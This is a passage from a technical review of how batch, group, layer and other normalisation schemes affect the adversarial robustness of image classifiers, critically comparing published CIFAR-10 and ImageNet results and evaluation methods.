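|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary network) | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Statistics only | 93.6–93.7 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Parameters only | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Statistics and parameters | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| The whole network, adversarially from the start | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Updating the statistics alone gave no robustness, but updating them along with the parameters gave about 70% of the robustness of full adversarial training. Updating the parameters alone also did poorly, which is surprising because a suitable scale and shift could make up for any fixed statistics at inference. A likely reason is that the parameters were trained with the statistics of adversarial batches, but the network used the old stored averages to make predictions.

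Walter and colleagues think the layers achieve this by turning off fragile features. The effective multiplier $m$ was lower on average after fine-tuning, which weakens many channels. When they instead started from random filters and adversarially trained only the normalisation layers, robust accuracy was 2%. Ordinary training had therefore produced some filters useful for robustness, but adversarially training the filters provided some robustness that the normalisation layers could not.

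On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille's fine-tuning raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73% but gave a normally trained network no robustness. Walter and colleagues did obtain some robustness, possibly because they used a smaller perturbation limit (8 instead of 16) and simpler images. Xie and Yuille's fine-tuning changed both the statistics and the learned parameters, so the gain in clean accuracy does not show what new statistics alone would achieve.

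### When separating either part is enough

A method that splits the normalisation layers differently provides evidence that statistics can matter. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) introduced DAJAT, which trains on several altered copies of each image. One copy has only simple changes such as cropping and flipping, while the others may also have different colours, contrast or brightness. Each kind of copy has its own normalisation layers, which its clean and adversarial versions share. At inference the network uses the normalisation layers for the copies with only simple changes.

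The table shows results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attack is GAMA, which gave robust accuracies within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's for this network with fully separate layers.

| Separate for the two kinds of copy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and parameters | 88.90 | 57.22 |
| Statistics only | 88.61 | 56.91 |
| Parameters only | 88.86 | 57.01 |
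| Neither | 89.08 | 53.86 |

Either change recovered more than 90% of the benefit of full separation, much as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment at the same limit. Addepalli and colleagues found that the two sets of statistics had very high cosine similarity. But when they used the wrong set at inference in the network with shared parameters, robust accuracy fell from 56.91% to 45.41%. Cosine similarity does not depend on overall size, so it would not detect a doubling of every variance. Small differences may also add up over many layers.

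Penalising disagreement between the copies' predictions helped in this setting too, raising the robust accuracy of a ResNet18 with a single set of layers from 4.2% to 43.6%. Using separate layers raised it further, to 51.8%.

### Later uses of the older explanation

Later papers often still explain dual layers by the difference between clean and adversarial distributions. *EntProp* (2024) mentions that dual layers separate the parameters as well as the statistics, but explains this through the two-domain hypothesis. Tareen and colleagues' 2025 work on SOLAR justifies separate layers by a distribution mismatch. It also introduces a separate final classifier for each network width, which involves no normalisation statistics. The benefits of these classifiers fit loosely with the two-task view, although different widths are not the same as clean and adversarial tasks.

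Waseda and colleagues also say their split layers solve a problem of mixed distributions. On CIFAR-100, with the stop-gradient in place, splitting the layers of a wide network raised clean accuracy from 61.8% to 67.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 24.5%. Splitting also gave each path its own parameters, so these gains are equally compatible with the two-task hypothesis.

### Consequences for methods that change only the statistics

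The best case for changing only the statistics is Zhang and colleagues' network with separate statistics at 8/255. When it used its clean statistics for every input, its accuracy was 89.22% on clean images and 42.95% under AutoAttack. This approach doesn't require identifying adversarial inputs or adding images at inference. Compared with Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the network's clean accuracy is about 6 points higher, but its robust accuracy is about 6 points lower. At 16/255, using the clean statistics for every input left no robustness.

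Batch norm shaping is closer to the single-layer network, because it normalises clean and adversarial images together and has one set of parameters. At the perturbation limit that Zhang and Ma used, Zhang and colleagues' single-layer network kept 49.75% accuracy under PGD but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Zhang and Ma's 53.3%, measured with matching batch statistics, could overestimate robustness in a similar way. Zhang and Ma's network was wider, trained on three clean images for each adversarial one, and used batch statistics for prediction. Any of these differences might make it more robust, but testing that would require a stronger attack.

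The high clean accuracy of batch norm shaping is another reason for caution. In Zhang and colleagues' hybrid training experiments, every setting with more than 90% clean accuracy had less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and Ma's network had 94.2% clean accuracy. The pattern has exceptions, since much larger networks have combined such clean accuracy with real robustness, but it is what one would expect from a network that relies on fragile features for clean images.

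The experiment with recomputed statistics also suggests that adding clean images at inference contributes little robustness. When clean statistics replaced adversarial ones, with the parameters fixed and the resulting network attacked directly, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.4 points at 8/255 and 1.9 points at 16/255. This supports the view that the 61.4% for Zhang and Ma's ordinary PGD-trained network came from an attack that used the wrong statistics.

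## Replacing or removing batch statistics

Removing batch normalisation lets a network train on clean and adversarial images together and keep most of its clean accuracy, but it has added little robustness against strong attacks. After this hybrid training on ImageNet, a ResNet50 without normalisation layers classified 74.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 59.3% for one with batch normalisation. Under a fast version of AutoAttack, the network without normalisation scored 9.4% and the one with batch normalisation 6.2%. Papers on methods that keep batch statistics but compute them differently report much larger gains in robustness, though only under weaker attacks.

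### Dividing by the range

Awais and colleagues had raised accuracy under PGD by predicting with batch statistics, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the inference batch was small. They therefore designed RobustNorm, a layer that subtracts the batch mean and divides by a power of the range instead of by the standard deviation:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{r_B^{\,p}},\qquad r_B=\max_i x_i-\min_i x_i.$$

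One alternative to batch normalisation divides activations by their range instead of their standard deviation. It draws on research suggesting that batch normalisation helps mainly by stopping activations from growing too large, in which case other ways of limiting their size might work too. Calculating the range takes only the largest and smallest values, with no stored estimate. Other research had linked robustness to removing outliers, and the range responds strongly to them. Suppose a channel has nine values of 0 and one of 10, so its mean is 1, its standard deviation 3 and its range 10. After the mean is subtracted, dividing by the standard deviation turns the outlier into 3, whereas dividing by the range turns it into 0.9.

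Dividing by the full range made the early stages of training harder, so Awais and colleagues added the power $p$. They used 0.2 in all their experiments because training converged fastest at that value. Such a small power weakens the argument about outliers. In the example, the divisor becomes $10^{0.2} \approx 1.58$, so the outlier becomes 5.7, larger than with batch normalisation. The layer also no longer removes differences in scale. If every activation grows tenfold, the output of batch normalisation stays the same, but RobustNorm's output at $p = 0.2$ grows by a factor of $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$.

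Other values of $p$ gave higher accuracy under attack than 0.2, including 0.05 in a version of the layer that uses the stored mean. At that power, a range of 10 becomes a divisor of 1.12, so the layer hardly rescales anything. The gain may therefore come from normalising less rather than from better statistics. That would fit the earlier finding that normally trained networks are harder to attack without batch normalisation.

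RobustNorm's accuracy fell less than batch normalisation's when inference batches were small, and using the stored mean reduced the drop further. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent. The first four rows are for CIFAR-10, and the last is for ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | PGD, batch norm | PGD, RobustNorm | PGD, RobustNorm with stored mean | C&W, batch norm | C&W, RobustNorm |
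|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | 20.8 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 12.7 | 29.2 |
| ResNet50 | 26.3 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 12.5 | 32.2 |
| VGG11 | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 42.9 | 61.6 |
| VGG16 | 51.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 30.1 | 50.1 |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 4.4 | 20.5 | 18.7 | 3.4 | 22.8 |

With the new layer, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 62.9% to 61.6%. But switching to the range added only 1.5 points under the same PGD attack, because ordinary batch normalisation with batch statistics had already reached 19.0%. The switch seems to matter more on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet38 had reached 52.5% with batch statistics.

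The C&W results cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 figures. With batch normalisation, the ResNet38 was 8 points less accurate under C&W than under PGD, but with RobustNorm the gap was 43 points. C&W has no fixed perturbation limit, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for PGD, but such a large increase in the gap suggests that PGD was less effective against the new layer. One possible cause is very large class scores, which a layer that barely rescales its inputs would allow. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which almost vanishes when a network is extremely confident, whereas C&W uses the class scores directly.

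Awais and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or an attack designed for RobustNorm. Their batch-normalised baselines resemble their normally trained networks, so the RobustNorm networks probably had no adversarial training either. An accuracy of 72% under PGD would be surprisingly high for a network trained without adversarial training. In their 2023 account of the method, Muhammad and colleagues call it "first steps towards a solution".

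### Shrinking the estimates

Another approach keeps the mean and variance but estimates them differently. A batch normalisation layer has to estimate hundreds of means at once, each from a limited sample. Statisticians have known since 1961 that when there are at least three means, pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point lowers their total expected squared error. If $X$ contains one noisy observation of each of $c$ means, with a noise variance of 1, the James–Stein estimator is

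$$\hat\theta = \left(1-\frac{c-2}{\|X\|^2}\right)X.$$

For example, if the squares of ten observations sum to 20, the factor is $1 - 8/20 = 0.6$, so every estimate moves 40% of the way to zero. Individual estimates can get worse, but the total error is smaller on average.

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to a layer with $c$ channels and $n$ values per channel. They replace the batch mean and variance with

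$$\mu^{\mathrm{JS}}=\left(1-\frac{(c-2)\,s^2}{\|\mu_B\|^2}\right)\mu_B,\qquad \sigma_i^{2,\mathrm{JS}}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma_i^2+a\,V,$$

where $\mu_B$ is the vector of channel means, $s^2$ is its estimated variance and $V$ is the geometric mean of all the channel variances. The means move towards zero, and each variance gains a small share of the common value $V$. The variance has its own formula because sample variances follow a gamma distribution, not a normal one. An earlier method by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu had used the James–Stein formula for both.

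The constant $a$ is at most about $4/n$, so the formula changes the variance of most channels very little. In a layer with 512 channels and 512 values per channel, a typical channel's variance increases by about 0.6%. But a variance of one thousandth of $V$ grows almost ninefold, which reduces the layer's scaling factor for that channel to about a third of its original value. Variance shrinkage therefore mainly affects nearly inactive channels, which batch normalisation would otherwise amplify strongly.

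How much the means change depends on what $s^2$ means. Suppose a layer's channels have variance 1 and means of 0.5 or −0.5 in equal numbers. If $s^2$ is the sampling error of a single mean, shrinkage multiplies the means by about 0.99, which hardly matters. If it is the spread of the means across channels, the factor is 0.004, and the layer almost stops subtracting the mean. Ivolgina and colleagues describe $s^2$ as the variance of the vector of means, which fits the second reading better. The large effect of mean shrinkage in their experiments also supports that reading.

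#### The risk under perturbation

Their main theoretical claim is that shrinkage still lowers the expected squared error when an attacker perturbs the data. They model an attack as random noise $Y$ that averages zero, rarely takes extreme values and is independent of the data. The layer receives $Z = X + Y$, where $X$ has the true means $\theta$ and variance 1.

Their proof of this claim does not work. It uses Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average, in the wrong direction. The proof for the variances contains the same kind of mistake. For the means, one can calculate the change in error directly by applying Stein's identity to $X$ while holding $Y$ fixed:

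$$R_{\mathrm{JS}}-R_{Z}=-(c-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\|Z\|^2}\right]-2(c-2)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Z\cdot Y}{\|Z\|^2}\right].$$

The first term is always a gain from shrinkage, but the second can be a loss. If $\theta$ is long and the perturbation lies along it with variance $v$, the total is approximately

$$\frac{(c-2)\,\big(2v-(c-2)\big)}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Shrinkage therefore increases the error when $v$ exceeds $(c-2)/2$. With three channels, a perturbation of 1 or −1 along the vector of true means is enough to increase the error. In the layer with 512 channels, the threshold is about 3% of a standard deviation in each channel. The claim holds for normally distributed noise that is equally strong in every direction, and it may hold for other small perturbations, but the theorem does not limit the size of the perturbations.

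The noise model also describes attacks poorly, because an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the image, and Awais and colleagues found that PGD tends to shift a channel's statistics in the same direction from batch to batch. Even a more accurate estimate of the clean mean would not guarantee a correct prediction.

Ivolgina and colleagues also argue that shrinkage makes the layer less sensitive, because a larger variance means a smaller multiplier. This is true for most channels, but their formula slightly lowers the variance in channels where it is more than about four times $V$.

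#### Experiments with shrinkage

They trained a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent with batches of 64 images.

| Test | Standard | Means shrunk | Means and variances shrunk | Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| 3% random noise | 30.2 | 54.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 |
| FGSM, limit 0.03 | 0.1 | 26.8 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
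| PGD, limit 0.03 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 28.6 |

The noise test does not match the theory. The density that Ivolgina and colleagues give for the noise is that of a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no finite variance. These outliers badly distort an ordinary batch mean and variance, so the test may exaggerate the benefit of changing how the layer computes them.

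The PGD attack is weak because its five steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.02 from its starting value, which is less than the smallest limit of 0.03. The results are likely to overstate robustness. Accuracy still fell to 8.4% when the limit was raised to 0.3, perhaps because the attack started from a random point within the larger limit.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, shrinkage raised the usual overlap score from 9.4 to 38.1 under FGSM with a limit of 0.03, but only from 1.8 to 10.4 under PGD with the same limit. Ivolgina and colleagues also classified brain scans with added noise, but most differences between methods were no larger than the variation between runs.

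### Normalising each image separately

Group normalisation computes its statistics within a single image, so there is no need to choose which images contribute to them. In hybrid training on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16, Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 with group normalisation reached 67.5% accuracy on clean images and 39.0% under 2,000-step PGD. Increasing the attack from 500 to 2,000 steps lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

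That is a better combination than the 64.4% on clean images and 38.3% under attack that dual batch normalisation reached with its adversarial layers. The operator also doesn't require choosing between layers. But the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. When Rebuffi and colleagues used an untargeted attack, hybrid training with group normalisation left almost no robustness.

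When a network trains on adversarial images alone, there is no mixture to avoid, and batch normalisation does better. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, compared several kinds of normalisation on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Their ResNet-18 results, in percent, were:

| Normalisation | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
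| Batch | 81.8 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Group | 76.7 | 45.7 | 41.8 |
| Layer | 79.8 | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| Instance | 77.1 | 42.8 | 38.3 |

Batch normalisation also came first with a wider network and on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports the same order, with batch normalisation ahead of group and instance normalisation, particularly on Tiny ImageNet. The case for replacing batch normalisation therefore depends on training with clean images as well as adversarial ones, because a single set of statistics then has to serve both.

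### Removing the normalisation layers

Wang and colleagues removed the layers altogether in a method they call NoFrost, short for normaliser-free robust training. A deep network without normalisation is normally hard to train, because the size of its activations can drift from layer to layer. NoFrost uses a ResNet design by Brock and colleagues that controls the weights instead. For each unit $i$, scaled weight standardisation replaces the weight $W_{ij}$ on input $j$ with

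$$\hat W_{ij}=g\,\frac{W_{ij}-m_i}{s_i\sqrt N},$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's weights, $N$ is the number of its inputs and $g$ is a fixed number. (Wang and colleagues define $N$ as the batch size, but the formula only works as intended with the number of inputs.) The new weights add up to 0 and their squares to $g^2$. With $g = 1$, for instance, the weights 1, 2, 3 and 6 become about −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80.

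If the inputs are independent, with the same mean $a$ and variance $v$, the output then has

$$\text{mean}=a\sum_j\hat W_{ij}=0,\qquad \text{variance}=v\sum_j\hat W_{ij}^2=g^2v.$$

The network keeps its activations centred and at a steady scale without computing their statistics. It behaves the same way in training and at inference, and one image cannot affect the result for another. The weights cancel any shift that is equal across all of a unit's inputs, though an attack can still shift different channels by different amounts.

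#### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues trained on clean and adversarial images with equal weight, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8. The table compares NoFrost with the same hybrid training on an ordinary ResNet50. APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size automatically.

| Test | Batch normalisation | NoFrost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 59.28 | 74.06 |
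| 20-step PGD | 13.57 | 22.45 |
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 7.80 | 11.96 |
| C&W | 11.02 | 19.17 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 10.28 | 36.11 |
| Square Attack, 400 queries | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| Fast AutoAttack | 6.23 | 9.36 |

The NoFrost paper's summary gives 23.56% for NoFrost under PGD, slightly more than the 22.45% in its detailed results. With either figure, the gain in clean accuracy is much more certain than the gain in robustness. NoFrost came within 2 points of a normally trained ResNet50's 76.06% on clean images, but its robustness advantage shrank from 9 points under PGD to 3 under AutoAttack. The fast version of AutoAttack runs only its two gradient attacks, so the full set might lower both figures.

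Removing normalisation does not by itself make a network robust. After training on clean images only, the same normaliser-free design reached 75.02% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. In hybrid training with a ResNet26, replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation raised clean accuracy only from 52.7% to 56.8%, whereas NoFrost reached 70.1%. All three networks had between 10% and 13% accuracy under PGD.

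NoFrost compares more favourably with dual batch normalisation. Wang and colleagues blended the class scores from the dual network's clean and adversarial layers in various proportions. The dual network needed 90% of the weight on its adversarial layers to match the 6.3% robust accuracy of their NoFrost ResNet26 under APGD, and its clean accuracy was then 57.1%. With only the clean layers, its clean accuracy was 69.7%, close to NoFrost's, but it had no robustness. The comparison leaves out ordinary PGD training on adversarial images alone, which was more robust than dual batch normalisation in Xie and Yuille's experiments.

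NoFrost's ResNet50 had lower clean accuracy at perturbation limits of 2 and 4 than at 8, although weaker training attacks should leave clean accuracy higher. At a limit of 8, its clean accuracy was 74.1%. In a separate comparison, it had 69.9% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a limit of 2, and 66.1% and 36.1% at a limit of 4.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in hybrid training with a single set of batch normalisation layers, though the settings may have differed. Doubling the limit to 16 raised their network's clean accuracy but removed most of the little robustness that remained. If that network had learned to recognise the images produced by its training attack, NoFrost may partly have done the same. This would also help explain why NoFrost's accuracy at a limit of 8 varied so widely between attacks, from 9.4% to 36.1% among gradient-based ones.

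The results at the smaller limits are less suspicious, because increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowered accuracy by less than half a point. At a limit of 4, NoFrost was about 4 points more robust than two faster forms of adversarial training and 6 to 11 points more accurate on clean images.

### Choosing the normalisation at random

Dong and colleagues noticed that adversarial images made for a network with one kind of normalisation often fail against a network with another. Adversarially trained networks kept around 50% accuracy when attacked directly, but usually about 70% on images made for a network with different normalisation. For example, a network with layer normalisation was 71.3% accurate on images made for a network with batch normalisation and 74.3% accurate on images made for one with instance normalisation.

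Random normalisation aggregation gives each normalisation layer a batch version, which uses stored averages, and an instance version. Each time the network processes an image, it picks one version at random for each layer. A network with 20 such layers has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible paths, so an attacker who computes gradients along one path is almost certain to face a different one when the network makes its prediction.

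One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random path through the normalisation layers.
2. Craft adversarial images with PGD along that path.
3. Draw another random path.
4. Update the weights on the adversarial images, using the second path.

Dong and colleagues support the choice of layers with an upper bound on how often an attack on one network, $a$, also succeeds on another, $b$:

$$T\le\frac{R_a+R_b}{\ell-G\,\epsilon\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\,\epsilon^2}.$$

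Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the networks' average losses, $\ell$ is the smallest loss towards the attacker's target class and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. $G$ is the largest gradient, $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient can change and $S$ measures how similar the two networks' gradients are. The bound is lower when the gradients are smaller, smoother and less alike.

Normalising within an image reduces the gradient, because adding a constant to a group of values or rescaling them does not change the output. If a group has just two different values, the layer always outputs 1 and −1, so small changes have no effect. With batch normalisation using stored averages, the output still changes when values are shifted or rescaled. Dong and colleagues also found that gradients were less similar between batch and instance normalisation than between two types from the same family. Pairing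 batch and instance normalisation gave the most robust network in their tests, with 65.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for group and layer normalisation together.

The gradient comparison assumes the two networks share weights and have equal scale parameters and standard deviations. The bound also covers only an attack made for a single network, but an attacker can target many paths at once.

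#### Tests of the randomised network

The table gives percent accuracy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Test | Batch normalisation | Random batch or instance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.84 | 84.29 |
| FGSM | 56.70 | 63.10 |
| 20-step PGD | 52.16 | 60.69 |
| C&W | 78.46 | 84.45 |
| DeepFool | 0.35 | 76.73 |
| AutoAttack | 47.69 | 65.61 |

These figures show that several attacks stopped working properly. The network did better against AutoAttack, usually the hardest test, than against a single FGSM step. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so many of its outputs may have been clean images. Under C&W, accuracy was slightly higher than on clean images. The jump under DeepFool resembles the one Zhang and Ma measured for batch norm shaping, where a perturbation that only just crossed one decision boundary did not cross another.

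Expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random draws, is the natural attack here. Dong and colleagues mention it among earlier work but do not include it in their main results. They raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, which lowered accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.9%, but more steps do not replace averaging if each gradient comes from a single path. With 32 paths per step, a 20-step attack would need 640 gradients, which is feasible. All the paths share the same convolutional filters, so some perturbation probably works on many paths.

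Some of the improvement may remain under such an attack, because the network trains on perturbations made for other paths. The higher clean accuracy can be confirmed without an attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that it is higher because images crafted for one path are milder training examples for another.

On ImageNet, a randomised ResNet-50 had 54.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255, but that test has the same weakness. Using more kinds of normalisation can also make training fail. A network that switched among batch, instance, group and layer normalisation, and was trained on attacks made for its own path, reached only 10.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing.

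### Layer normalisation in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation, which normalises each image patch by itself, so they have no batch statistics that an attacker could shift or that could differ between training and inference. This has not made them clearly more robust. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues between a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size. When both used the transformer's training recipe, their robustness to PGD and AutoAttack was indistinguishable. The comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because the two designs differ in many other ways, but it gives no sign of a large benefit from layer normalisation.

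Layer normalisation does not solve the problem of hybrid training either. It computes each image's statistics separately, but Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer still had no robustness until they gave clean and adversarial images some separate parameters.

Two papers from 2026 look at other parts of the transformer. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses a model in which adversarial training updates only the attention matrices, so its theory does not cover learned normalisation parameters. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, by Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, studies massive activations, a few internal values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Earlier research had traced them partly to the way normalisation interacts with other layers.

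Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations changed both figures by about a percentage point or less. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that massive activations move an image's internal representation away from the points where units switch on or off, so that small perturbations change the network's behaviour less.

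Massive activations could also steady the statistics that layer normalisation computes. Suppose a patch has 192 values, one equal to 100 and the rest with mean 0 and variance 1. The overall variance is about 53. If an attack doubled the variance of the ordinary values, the overall variance would rise by only 2%, whereas without the massive activation it would double. Since massive activations hardly depend on the input, the layer would then act almost as if its statistics were fixed. Fahradyan and colleagues did not test this. They also found massive activations in a ResNet18, so any link with robustness is not specific to layer normalisation.
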